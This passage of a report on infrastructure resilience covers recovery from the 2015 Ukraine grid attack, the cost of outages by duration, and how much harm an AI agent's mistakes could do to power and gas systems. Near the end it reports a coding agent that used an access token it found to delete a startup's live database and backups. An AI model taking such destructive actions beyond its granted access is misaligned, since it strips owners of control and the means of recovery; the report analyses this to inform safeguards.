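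Kyivoblenergo had reconnected all 80,000 of its affected customers by 6:56 p.m. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reports that the affected companies took three to six hours to restore power.

The circumstances favoured a quick recovery. The intruders used a command that only interrupts supply, so the breakers and transformers still worked. Because the national transmission grid was still running, crews had live power at the substations and did not need a black start. Distribution substations mostly feed customers in one direction, so closing a breaker there seldom joins two live systems that might be out of step. The day was also unusually mild, with highs above 10 degrees Celsius in much of the country, so homes had not cooled far and would not have drawn much extra power when reconnected.

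### Months in manual mode

The companies then ran their networks without full remote control. ICS-CERT reported on 7 March 2016, 75 days after the attack, that all three were still operating under constraints. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the hardest-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks enough to return to normal.

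After an attack like this, a company has to replace the ruined devices and also establish that no malicious software remains on any computer it reconnects. Michael Assante of SANS, one of the analysts who studied the attack, told E&E News that other software could still have been present but undetected in the utilities' systems when the attack ended. A company that reconnects too early could lose control of its breakers again, so it makes sense to wait as long as the network can be run by hand.

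The American investigators gave no figure for the extra staff this required, but it can be estimated. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, and about five once leave and sickness are included. Staffing 50 substations that way would take about 250 people. Keeping ten two-person crews on duty around the clock, each covering five substations by truck, would take only about 100, but a customer might wait an hour or more for a crew after each fault.

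### What crews need

SANS points out that losing the control system does not by itself cause a blackout. Electricity keeps flowing through closed breakers, and local protective relays still trip them when a short circuit occurs. But operators cannot see an overload developing or switch customers to another line after a fault.

To restore power by hand, a crew needs a breaker that works without the control network. Many substations have a selector switch that transfers control to the local panel and blocks remote commands, including those from an intruder still in the system. The panel, the breaker's mechanism and the protective relays need power, usually from the substation's batteries. Before closing a breaker, the crew has to confirm that its relays still work, because closing it onto a short circuit without protection could destroy a transformer that the attack had left intact.

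The crew also has to know which breaker to close. A U.S. homeland security official, Suzanne Spaulding, credited the Ukrainian recovery to people "who got in trucks and knew where to go". If the digital drawings are on a wiped server, crews need paper ones. Those have to be current, since the digital map of the gas mains in the Merrimack Valley left out the sensing lines that mattered. Someone also has to coordinate the crews, because two crews working from different assumptions can overload a line or energise one that a third crew is repairing. Coordination requires radios or phones that do not depend on the company's computers.

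Driving time limits the pace. A rough estimate is

time = time to assemble crews + substations per crew × (travel + work at each one).

Suppose 50 substations have lost power, crews need half an hour to assemble, and each substation takes 15 minutes of work.

| Crews | 30 minutes' travel between substations | 90 minutes' travel |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 18 hours |
| 10 | 4¼ hours | 9¼ hours |
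| 25 | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| 50 | 1¼ hours | 2¼ hours |

In this invented example, ten crews with short drives would have matched the Ukrainian recovery time, while the same number with longer drives would have taken more than twice as long. Marty Edwards, the director of ICS-CERT, made the same point to E&E News about utilities whose equipment is scattered across several states. Recovery is much easier at a single site. When a second attack cut power in Kyiv in December 2016, engineers restored some of it within 30 minutes and all of it in an hour and a quarter, according to ITPro's *Researchers confirm that Ukraine outage was cyber attack*.

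The Ukrainian companies had no plan for attackers using their control systems against them. ICS-CERT attributes their quick recovery to experience of running the network by hand. Some of that experience probably came from dealing with shortages and outages, since many Ukrainians had lived with electricity rationing for most of a decade after independence, and two of the three affected areas were used to power cuts.

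### How an industry loses the ability

ICS-CERT warned that American infrastructure generally relies more on automation, and SANS doubted that highly automated utilities could restore large parts of their systems by hand, as the Ukrainians had. Each step towards automation makes sense on its own. If a control room can open a breaker 100 miles away in seconds, paying someone to live near it looks wasteful. When the local panel wears out, the cheapest replacement may be a digital device that depends on the same software as everything else. After some years, the company has fewer people who know the substations and fewer switches they can work by hand.

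In a 2015 paper, Assante and two colleagues described an earlier time when a worker called "Fred" slept at the substation with his dog and changed settings when told to. They proposed bringing back some people like him, or controls with no outside connection, at the most important parts of the grid. Tom Fanning, head of the utility Southern Company, argued that the industry could run manually because it used to.

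Others called this the wrong priority. Cris Thomas of the security company Tenable told E&E News that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence would be "a step backward", and that companies should write safer software and patch it faster. Siemens's American chief executive argued that a smarter grid prevents blackouts, though he conceded that it also gives attackers more ways in. Remote switching does improve everyday reliability, because it ends many small outages in minutes, without waiting for a crew to drive out. But a utility can use remote control on normal days and keep a manual fallback for the rare day when remote control fails. The cost is the staff, exercises and maintenance that the fallback needs, and a company will rarely see any return on them.

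In the ten years since the attack, utilities have mostly improved at detecting intruders. *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack*, written by a former National Grid protection manager who now works for the security company Dragos, describes better monitoring and a new American rule that requires it inside control networks. He also notes that substations still have remote access and operators still need to control the grid from a central room. That dependence will probably continue, so utilities still need to be able to run the grid by hand.

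### Skills that fade

A company that keeps its switches may still lose the skill to use them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation does the routine work that keeps operators in practice, but operators must still take over in the abnormal situations that demand the most skill.

Experiments suggest that some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Their hand-flying skills had held up fairly well, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising an instrument failure. If the same holds for grid crews, years of automation may leave them able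 to close a breaker but less sure which one to close next.

There is similar evidence from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

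People who start work after automation may never acquire the skill. In a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), programmers who used an AI assistant while learning an unfamiliar software library scored 17 percentage points lower on a later test than those who did not. None of these studies involved grid operators, and a few hours of programming is very different from years in a control room. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that staff will be ready to take over because their predecessors were.

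An AI agent that did most of a utility's switching could weaken the manual fallback in the same way, and the utility would need that fallback most if it had to remove the agent after a mistake. The utility can address this by having staff regularly run parts of the network with the agent disconnected, although this gives up some of the efficiency that justified using the agent.

### Norsk Hydro, Colonial Pipeline and Poland

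How much manual operation helps depends on the process, as three later attacks showed. In March 2019 ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Its smelters kept running with more manual work than usual. The division that presses aluminium into shaped profiles ran at about half capacity in the first days, and its building-products unit almost stopped. Staff worked from paper, and some retired workers came back to help. Hydro estimated that the first week cost it 300 to 350 million kroner.

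A smelter does much the same thing every hour, so experienced staff can keep it going by hand. Hydro could also operate its presses by hand, but a plant that makes hundreds of different profiles needs to know what each customer ordered. That information was on the locked computers, and staff could not recreate it from memory.

Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the U.S. East Coast, shut down its 5,500-mile system on 7 May 2021 after ransomware infected its business computers. The company stopped the pipeline itself to keep the ransomware from reaching its controls. It ran some sections by hand but did not begin a full restart until 12 May. The pipes and pumps were undamaged. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed a penalty of nearly $1 million, alleging that Colonial had not planned adequately for manual shutdown and restart and that this had worsened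 the disruption. Better preparation might have let more fuel through, though operating thousands of miles of pipeline by hand would have taken far more people than operating a group of substations.

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, reported in January 2026 that the hackers had damaged control devices at the farms and cut the farms' communications with the grid operators. The farms kept generating electricity, and the plant kept supplying heat because its security software blocked the destructive program.

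Operators in Poland did not have to restore supply, because no command had interrupted it. The turbines and solar inverters kept running under their local controls. Losing remote control still made the grid less safe, because operators could no longer monitor the wind and solar farms or reduce their output. When Spain restarted its grid in April 2025, generation that operators could not control made some islands unstable. The same could have happened in Poland if a blackout had occurred before the devices were replaced.

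| Attack | What failed | Manual operation | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Remote control and devices at substations | Crews closed breakers | Back in 3 to 6 hours |
| Norsk Hydro, 2019 | Company computers | Good at smelters, partial elsewhere | Reduced output for weeks in some units |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Business computers, then a precautionary shutdown | Some sections only | Main system shut for five days |
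| Poland, 2025 | Remote control devices at wind and solar farms | Not needed to keep generating | None |

### Loss of control and loss of equipment

Manual operation shortens the stage of recovery in which operators regain control. Suppose an attack on the invented town with a single transformer opens its breaker and ruins the control computers, which take ten days to rebuild. Finding the fault takes two hours and re-energising takes three. If the town depends on the computers, it waits a little over ten days for power. If a crew can reach the substation and take control by hand in four hours, power returns after nine hours.

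If the attack also destroys the transformer and there is no spare, working by hand saves almost no time, because technicians can rebuild the computers while the factory builds a replacement.

Ukraine has needed both kinds of preparation since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* reports that some observers attribute Ukraine's resilience to cyberattacks partly to operators' skill in using manual controls when they could not fully see their systems. Stocks of spare equipment that Ukraine had built up before the invasion were among the things that helped against physical attacks.

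SANS and E-ISAC recommend counting spares for control devices as well. The devices ruined in 2015 were far cheaper and smaller than a transformer, but each substation needed its own. A company that keeps a few spares for ordinary failures could run out if an attack or a faulty software update disabled the devices everywhere at once. Crews would then have to stay at the substations until new devices arrived.

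Manual operation is also too slow to prevent damage that develops in minutes. In the Merrimack Valley, houses were burning before a technician could shut off the regulators. Crews driving from site to site can restore a network that its protective devices have kept intact, but they cannot replace those devices.

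## How the cost of an outage grows with its duration

A day-long outage costs far less than 24 times as much as an hour-long one, and recent American surveys suggest it costs about six times as much. Few measurements exist for outages longer than a day, so researchers estimate their cost with models of the whole economy. The results depend heavily on assumptions about how people adapt.

### Asking customers

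The main American tool for estimating outage costs is the Interruption Cost Estimate (ICE) Calculator, a website from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that utilities use to judge whether a grid improvement is worth its price. The original version used surveys from 1989 to 2012. Larsen (2025), who leads the project, listed its weaknesses, including the age of the surveys and the limited data on outages longer than 12 hours.

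Larsen, Carney and Eto (2026) describe the replacement in *ICE Calculator 2*. Between December 2022 and June 2025, they and their colleagues collected usable answers from 4,156 households and 5,287 other customers, here called businesses, though they include schools and hospitals. The outage scenarios lasted up to five minutes, two hours, eight hours or 24 hours.

Households lose mostly comfort and convenience, which are hard to price, so the survey asked what they would pay for a backup service that prevented the outage. A household that accepted $5 might then hear an offer of $10. If it refused the second price, its answer lay between the two. Businesses estimated their losses directly:

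cost = lost production + extra costs, such as restarting − savings, such as unused materials.

Production that a business can make up later does not count as lost, but the overtime does.

The household figures are probably somewhat low for long outages. The highest price in the 24-hour scenario was $120, and 27% of the households offered that price accepted it, so some would have paid more. Few of the largest businesses responded. Sites that use more than 5,000 kilowatts on average, such as aluminium smelters, gave 35 responses against a target of 483. Utilities paid for the surveys and use the results to justify spending, although consumer advocates sat on the committee that reviewed the questions.

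### The first 24 hours

The table gives the calculator's average cost per customer in 2025 dollars. The last two columns show each cost increase divided by the number of extra hours.

| Length of outage | Household | Business | Each extra hour, household | Each extra hour, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | $1.83 | $548 | | |
| 2 hours | $10.91 | $3,571 | $4.74 | $1,577 |
| 8 hours | $26.62 | $7,708 | $2.62 | $690 |
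| 24 hours | $56.66 | $13,878 | $1.88 | $386 |

A five-minute power outage costs a business more than an additional hour late in a day-long outage, because machines stop in the middle of a job and staff have to restart them however soon the power returns. *Business Blackout* (Lloyd's, 2015), a study by the insurance market and the University of Cambridge, cites an older estimate that outages cost the United States about $96 billion a year, 67% of it from interruptions of five minutes or less.

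The cost of an outage varies widely with how much electricity a business uses. A day without power costs $1,460 for a business at the 5th percentile of electricity use and $41,525 for one at the 95th. Losses are smaller at weekends, in the evening and when the utility gives advance warning.

The figures in the table come from a formula that smooths the survey answers. The formula fits the business answers well from two hours onwards, but for the shortest outage businesses reported an average cost of $1,001, nearly twice the formula's $548. There is therefore good evidence that the first minutes are costly, but the exact cost is uncertain.

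Engineers often divide the cost of an outage by the electricity that customers would otherwise have used, which gives the cost per unserved kilowatt-hour. For businesses, this falls from $358 in a five-minute outage to $31 in a day-long one, and for households from $20.59 to $2.18. A planner who applied the five-minute value to a day-long blackout would overstate the loss to businesses more than tenfold.

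### Why the curve can turn upwards

The U.S. energy laboratory NREL offers a calculator that divides a building's outage costs into fixed costs, which occur as soon as the power fails, costs that grow with time, and spoilage. For example, a hypothetical cold store might lose $5,000 immediately, $500 for each hour without power, and $20,000 of stock after four hours.

| Length of outage | Total cost | Average per hour |
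|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| 3 hours | $6,500 | $2,167 |
| 5 hours | $27,500 | $5,500 |
| 24 hours | $37,000 | $1,542 |

The average hourly cost of an outage falls as the fixed cost spreads over more hours, jumps when the stock spoils, and then falls again. Across a region, smelters, water tanks and heated buildings reach their limits at different times. Whether the regional cost curve turns upwards depends on how many reach their limits together.

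Shortages can also spread from one industry to the next. *Electricity supply interruptions* applies an input-output model, which tracks what each industry buys from the others, to 101 sectors of the Scottish economy. In this model, the cost per unserved megawatt-hour nearly doubles between a one-minute and a three-hour outage, while the American surveys show it falling steeply. One likely reason is that the surveys capture the immediate cost of stopping and restarting, whereas the model includes losses that take time to spread through supply chains.

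Electricity North West's *Methodology for estimating the costs of long duration supply interruptions* (2025) similarly criticizes the standard British value per unit of electricity not supplied. That value comes from questions about fairly short outages, so it leaves out harm that only long ones cause. The company, which runs a regional distribution network, says no established method exists for estimating the cost of longer outages.

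### Beyond one day

Larsen and colleagues did not design the ICE surveys for outages longer than 24 hours. The surveys also did not cover how the size of the blacked-out area would change a customer's costs, which matters even in a shorter outage. If one restaurant loses power, its customers can eat elsewhere and the city loses little, but if every restaurant does, they can't, and suppliers outside the area lose orders too. Few people can estimate such effects in a survey, because the effects depend on what everyone else does.

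The surveys asked customers how they would cope with a three-day outage across a 20-mile radius. Most households said they would move some or all of the family to somewhere with power, and most businesses said they would close until it returned. Only about 17% of households and 14% of businesses had backup generation. Moving works if there are enough rooms within reach, which is less likely when several states have lost power.

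*Power Outage Economics Tool* (Larsen, Carvallo and colleagues, 2024) describes the laboratory's second tool for these cases, a model of the regional economy calibrated with a survey of how customers of the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison would respond to a long blackout. Sue Wing, Larsen and colleagues (2025) later published the model in a scientific journal. According to USC Price School, whose economists took part, the model also includes what people spend on adapting, such as generators, hotels and meals. It relies on what customers say they would do, and its losses are calculated, not observed.

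### One region dark for an hour, a day and a month

Suppose an American region loses all its power at once and gets it back all at once. The estimate makes these assumptions:

- The region has 1 million households and 91,000 businesses, about the same ratio as in the ICE surveys.
- Each customer loses the calculator's average amount, and the losses can be added together.
- Between five minutes and two hours, each doubling of the outage raises costs by the same percentage. This gives $7.39 per household and about $2,370 per business for one hour.
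- The region has 2.5 million people, who produce $250 each per day, or $625 million in total.
- The estimate leaves out deaths and damage to the grid itself.

A month is outside the calculator's range, so the table extends the curve in two ways. The first assumes that each tripling of the outage's length multiplies a business's cost by 1.80 and a household's by 2.13, as it does from 8 to 24 hours, so each additional hour adds less than the one before. The second assumes a constant hourly cost after the first day, equal to the average between the 8th and 24th hours.

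| Outage | Households | Businesses | Total | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $7 million | $216 million | $223 million | $223 million |
| 1 day | $57 million | $1.26 billion | $1.32 billion | $55 million |
| 30 days, costs keep slowing | $0.6 billion | $7.8 billion | $8.4 billion | $12 million |
| 30 days, costs stop slowing | $1.4 billion | $25.7 billion | $27 billion | $38 million |

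These totals can be checked against the region's output. The one-hour loss is almost nine times what the region produces in an hour, which is possible because a brief cut can spoil a batch or stop a factory for the rest of the day. The one-day loss is about twice a day's output. Spoiled stock and damaged equipment could explain part of the excess, but adding up local answers probably also counts some sales that would only have been delayed or made elsewhere.

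The region normally produces about $19 billion in 30 days. The higher estimate for a month-long outage is almost 50% more than that, so it is plausible only if damage to stock and buildings is severe. The lower estimate implies that more than half of normal production continues without grid power, which seems optimistic because most businesses expect to close within three days. A loss of $10 billion to $20 billion, before any lasting effects, is a reasonable guess.

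If an AI agent blacked out this region and restored power within five minutes, the outage would still cost about $52 million, based on the same figures.

### Fifty damaged generators

In the much larger scenario in Lloyd's study, attackers damage 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people lose power. Lloyd's calls the event improbable and does not present it as a prediction. Half of the area has power again within three days, and 90% within two weeks. The outage lasts longer in two more severe versions, the worst of which has 100 damaged generators.

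| | Mildest | Middle | Harshest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks until 90% have power | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Average time without power | 3.8 days | 8.1 days | 13.8 days |
| Direct losses | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| Lost U.S. output over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |

The 50 generators are only about 7% of the region's large ones. Much of the delay comes from companies keeping undamaged generators disconnected until they understand what happened. Repairs take three and a half months on average in the mildest version, so most customers have power long before the broken generators return. If owners found the cause in a day, the blackout could be much shorter even with the same damage.

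Lloyd's totals for direct losses come to about $16.1 billion for each day without power in all three versions, although Lloyd's states that these losses grow more slowly as the outage lengthens. The region accounted for 32% of U.S. production at the time, or about $16 billion a day. The direct loss is therefore roughly what the region would have produced, with little allowance for work that people catch up on later.

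The rest of the cost comes from a model of the national economy. In the model, consumption and labour productivity halve and exports stop in the affected areas while the power is off, and market confidence falls by 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the version. The total loss is 4.0 times the direct loss in the mildest version and 4.6 times in the harshest, because the economy doesn't fully recover until the third year. No comparable region has been without power for weeks, so those ratios are untested.

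Estimated losses also depend on the period a study covers. *A Risk Assessment Framework for the Socioeconomic Impacts of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure*, a British study of solar storms, uses the same company's economic model but counts losses over one year instead of five, so it leaves out any later losses.

### Comparing scenarios with real blackouts

Days after the Iberian blackout of April 2025, CEOE, Spain's main employers' association, estimated the loss at €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of annual output. That is about nine hours of Spanish production, for a blackout that lasted up to 16 hours in some places. The mildest Lloyd's scenario costs about 150 times as much. Most of that gap comes from the larger economy and the longer outage, and a further factor of four from the modelled aftermath. In both estimates, the loss while power is off is close to the value of normal production.

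The Texas storm of February 2021 is harder to compare. USC Price School cites losses as high as $130 billion, but the storm did much of its damage by freezing pipes and machinery. If the peak cut of 23,418 MW, which included neighbouring areas, had lasted three full days, customers would have missed about 1.7 billion kilowatt-hours, and a $130 billion loss would come to $77 per kilowatt-hour. The ICE figure for businesses in a day-long outage is $31, and households lose far less. The missing electricity alone is therefore unlikely to explain the total. The cold would have burst some pipes even without the outage, though fewer if buildings had stayed heated.

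### Deaths

Lloyd's expects heat deaths in nursing homes, hospital generator failures, road accidents, and illness from spoiled food and dirty water, but does not quantify them. The ICE figures also leave out the cost of deaths, although 23% of the households surveyed included someone with a serious medical condition that an outage could make worse.

Evidence from past outages suggests that deaths begin early. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the 2003 blackout, which lasted about a day in New York City, caused about 90 extra deaths there. Both accidental deaths and deaths from disease rose. The Texas health department attributed 246 deaths to the 2021 storm, about two-thirds of them to the cold, but it did not identify which deaths working heating would have prevented.

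The government-commissioned death toll for Hurricane Maria, spread over an average of about 108 days without electricity, comes to roughly 8 deaths per million people per day, compared with about 11 in New York. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the hurricane did other harm and the two places differ in climate and health care. The figures suggest that the toll grows with the length of the outage, but they don't show whether each further day is more dangerous than the last. People who depend on medical equipment are at risk within hours, while missed dialysis, unsafe water, and prolonged heat or cold endanger more people as the days pass.

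## How much harm an AI agent's mistaken action could do

An AI agent that isn't seeking power can still do harm if it pursues an assigned goal carelessly. As of late 2026, most agents known to be used in electricity and water systems only advise people. If an agent had direct control, its mistakes would usually cause a blackout lasting hours or days. Recovery could take months or years if the agent could also disable local protection or make the same error at many sites at once.

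### What AI systems do now

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025) is joint guidance on AI in control systems from nine government agencies in seven countries. According to the guidance, machine-learning models, which learn patterns from data, typically run close to the equipment. Most look for early signs of faults, but some local controllers run small models that balance loads or keep a process in a safe state. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, are typically used on the business side, sometimes with data copied from the control system.

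ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes models that forecast conditions on the Texas grid and give its operators recommendations in real time. CAISO, California's grid operator, uses language-model agents daily to review requests to take power stations and lines out of service. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026) reports that each night the agents check more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes, and that people make the final decisions. Khuhro's company, OATI, built the system, so this is a seller's account. Bad advice could still do harm if reviewers began approving it out of habit. For example, they might take two lines out of service at the same time when each was meant to back up the other.

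In July 2026, Emerson, which makes control systems for power and water plants, announced five agents that diagnose problems and recommend actions (Emerson 2026). One works out why a turbine's start-up sequence has stalled, and another ranks alarms when hundreds sound at once. Operators remain in control of the plant. T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies* reports that agents help the American utility Duke Energy study new connections to its grid, and that engineers make the decisions there too.

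Less public information is available about gas. According to Hammer's newsletter article *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, U.S. rules assume that a human controller runs each pipeline through a control system, and they require a rehearsed fallback to manual operation. These rules leave room for software that advises the controller.

AI acts directly in some places. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes systems that adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings, and reports that grid operators have started using AI to isolate faults.

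AI agents that would run a power grid are still research projects. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that EPRI won federal money in July 2026 for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local networks. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory plans to test AI aids for operators in its own control centre. *Grid-Agent* (2025) presents a prototype that corrects unsafe conditions on small test networks, and describes it as an exploration rather than a finished product. *Grid-Mind* (2026) presents a prototype that assesses new connections, and describes language-model agents for grid operations as at an early stage.

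Joint guidance from CISA and its partners advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in control systems. It also advises owners to limit AI's active control unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice. The guidance is voluntary. North America's security standards for the grid are mandatory, but almost all of them date from before generative AI became important, and they neither allow nor forbid it, according to a commentary on Energy Central.

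### How well agents do grid engineering

*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested agents on 41 kinds of task, such as choosing relay settings, scheduling generators and restoring service after a fault. A program recalculated the physics of each answer, so a convincing explanation did not raise the score. The two strongest agents met every hard limit in 40 of the 41 published cases and in all 41 newly generated ones.

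Agents using weaker models had average scores between 0.44 and 0.93 out of 1. One agent calculated a short-circuit current a thousand times too small, and an engineer who trusted that figure could buy circuit breakers too weak to interrupt a real fault. Companies may well choose these models because they are cheaper or can run on their own computers.

The tasks involved networks of a few nodes and no professional simulation software, so high scores don't show that an agent could run a real grid. Even the best result was one failure in 41. At that rate, an agent making 100 changes a day would break a limit two or three times daily, so its changes would still need checks.

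A second AI agent may be a poor check on the first. All three main agents in the test failed one battery-scheduling task in the same way. In another case, all three were right and the benchmark's checking program was wrong, but the program had agreed with the benchmark's reference solution because both contained the same error. Agreement between programs is weak evidence when they share a source of error, as the three instruments in British Columbia did.

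### Five questions

An owner can estimate the most harm an agent's mistake could do by asking:

1. What can the agent command?
2. Would local protection that the agent cannot change stop the damage?
3. How long would repair take?
4. How many sites can one error reach at once?
5. What does each day cost?

The protection in the second question needs its own sensors. If that protection fails, repair time depends partly on how many sites have failed, because they need the same repair crews and spare parts.

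Suppose *n* sites fail together and crews can repair *k* of them a day. The total time lost across all the sites is then

site-days lost = n × (n + 1) ÷ (2k).

If crews repair five sites a day, ten failed sites lose a total of 11 site-days of service and a hundred lose 1,010. Ten times as many failures therefore cause about 92 times as much lost service.

### An agent that schedules generation

Suppose the invented region from the cost estimates, with 1 million households and 91,000 businesses, has a demand of 6,000 MW. An AI agent sets the output of every power station and, to keep fuel costs down, leaves only 450 MW of spare capacity running. A 600 MW unit then trips. The grid is 150 MW short, so automatic load shedding cuts off 2.5% of demand. If the customers cut off are a typical mix and lose power for two hours, the mistake costs about $8 million.

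A worse schedule could leave too few plants able to control the voltage and black out the whole region. The agent cannot change the protective relays, so most machines would avoid permanent damage. A day without power would cost about $1.3 billion, and some people would probably die. Recovery could take longer if the black-start units failed too, as many might have in Texas in 2021 if the grid had collapsed.

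Some damage could still last. The contents of a smelter's pots could solidify during the blackout. The agent could also wear out a machine by running it in a range that its relays do not guard against, much as the load-sharing system at Sayano-Shushenskaya did. Such wear would probably wreck one plant at most, because it builds up at different rates in different machines.

### An agent that connects generators or changes protection

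An agent allowed to connect generators to the grid could break one with a single badly timed command. A separately wired synchronism check would block the command. Without that check, the generator could need months of repairs, as the damaged 800 MVA steam generator did. Each command affects one generator, and other stations can usually cover for it. Staff could stop the agent before it did the same elsewhere if they recognised what had happened.

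Changing protection settings could do more damage. Suppose an agent told to reduce unnecessary trips loosens the relays of 200 large transformers in one update. Each transformer normally has one short circuit a year that its relay must clear. The expected number of faults that meet a loosened relay is

faults = transformers × faults per year × days unnoticed ÷ 365.

Assume that backup relays catch nine faults in ten, and that any fault they miss destroys the transformer.

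| Time until someone notices | Faults | Transformers lost, backups working | Transformers lost, backups loosened too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 7 days | 3.8 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 30 days | 16 | 1.6 | 16 |

Engineers would probably investigate after losing one or two transformers, so losing sixteen over a month is unlikely. But a storm that caused many short circuits in one afternoon would leave them no time to investigate. If the region's shared stock held four spares, as in the earlier example, the owner would have to order the other twelve and probably wait more than two years for them.

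### One program for a hundred gas regulators

Suppose one program sets the pressure at 100 regulator stations, each serving 750 homes. A faulty update makes it treat every pressure as too low, so it opens all the valves.

If each station has a shut-off valve with its own sensor in the live main, the valves close and 75,000 homes lose gas. Crews must then close every meter and relight every home, as they did in Newport. Under the assumptions of the earlier relighting estimate, this would take 250 crews about 48 days, or 1,000 crews about two weeks.

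If there is no such valve and the homes have no regulators of their own, high-pressure gas reaches the appliances. If each home takes two crew-days, 1,000 crews would need about five months to finish. Scaling up from the Merrimack Valley accident gives roughly 1,200 damaged buildings, nine deaths and 20,000 families in temporary housing. One accident is a poor basis for such figures, and the toll could be worse because fire crews would have to cover a much larger area.

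Limiting the update to five stations would cut the homes at risk to 3,750. Even if all their appliances needed work, 250 crews could finish in about 33 days. The wrong pressure would show within minutes, so waiting an hour before updating the other stations would catch most errors of this kind. The same precaution would work less well for protective relays, whose faults can stay hidden for months.

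| | Scheduling agent | Agent that changes protection | Gas program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely command | Too little reserve or voltage support | Loosened relays | All valves opened |
| Protection it cannot change | Relays at each machine | Backup relays, if outside its control | Separate shut-off valves or house regulators, if fitted |
| Recovery time | Hours to days, longer if the restart fails | Years if spares run out | Weeks for relighting, months for appliance work |
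| Reach of one error | A region | Every relay in the update | 100 stations |
| Daily harm | About $1.3 billion on the first day | Little at first, then shortages at peak demand | Homes without heat, and families displaced if appliances are ruined |

### Why the ceiling may be low

Most commands on a power grid only interrupt supply. Local relays protect the machines, the rest of the grid can usually make up for the loss of any one machine, and crews can often take over by hand.

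A careless agent is also easier to contain than an attacker, because it would have to defeat the safeguards by accident. The more independent the safeguards are, the less likely that becomes.

No public investigation has blamed an AI agent for a large blackout or for broken equipment on a power, water or gas network. This is reassuring about agents that advise people, but it is weak evidence about agents with direct control, because few agents have had that control. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode the skills needed for manual operation.

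### Why it may not be

Software can spread one fault to many places before staff understand it. On 13 November 2026, new routers at two sites flooded the communications network of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs U.S. air traffic control. The Vanguard USA's *FAA Traces Nationwide Ground Stop to New Routers* (2026) reports that this disrupted 17 of the 22 centres that handle planes between airports. The FAA stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,500 flights that day.

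A failure at Microsoft the day before resembled a grid cascade. According to International Business Times UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings* (2026), a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July disabled some servers when traffic rose. Their traffic moved to the remaining servers and overloaded them until more than 80% had stopped responding. Full recovery took over 24 hours.

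Microsoft and the FAA both denied that AI was responsible, though their findings were preliminary. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that the U.S. homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that AI had probably caused that month's outages, repeating what someone in the technology industry had told him. His remark is much weaker evidence than the technical findings. The two failures show how far an ordinary fault can spread, but they don't establish that an AI agent caused either one.

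An agent can also destroy the means of recovery. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to International Business Times UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* (2026). The founder, Jer Crane, said the agent had been doing a routine task when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It found an access token stored elsewhere and used it to delete the data, as The Indian Express' *No warning, no confirmation* recounts. The deletion required no confirmation, and nothing limited what the token could do. Most of this is Crane's account, and others suggested that user error might have contributed.

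PocketOS lost data rather than machines, but its experience bears on the first of the five questions. An agent's real powers include any access it can find, so a list of what its owner meant to grant may be too short. A grid operator could lose the drawings, switching records and restart plans that crews rely on after a blackout. An agent still connected during a restart could also interfere directly, for example by changing a power station's output while operators were trying to hold the frequency steady in a small, isolated section of the grid. Switching the station to local control would prevent this if staff thought of it in time.

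Several AI agents could disrupt a grid together even if none malfunctioned. RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a grid while increasing the number of operators with AI, and at some point the grid's performance began to decline. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and the others struggled to understand those actions and respond. The simulations do not show how much AI a real grid could handle.

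Wam Voster, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in one of the G20 countries by 2028. In Computertrends' *Chybující AI*, he gives the example of a model that mistakes rising demand for instability and disconnects whole regions. Such a disconnection would mostly be reversible. The article gives no calculation behind the forecast. Voster recommends an override that authorised operators can use to stop the AI. That would help during a blackout, but it would come too late to protect a generator already connected out of phase.

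### What ordinary automation has already done

Accidents with ordinary automation support parts of both arguments.

| Accident | How far it reached | What broke |
|---|---|---|
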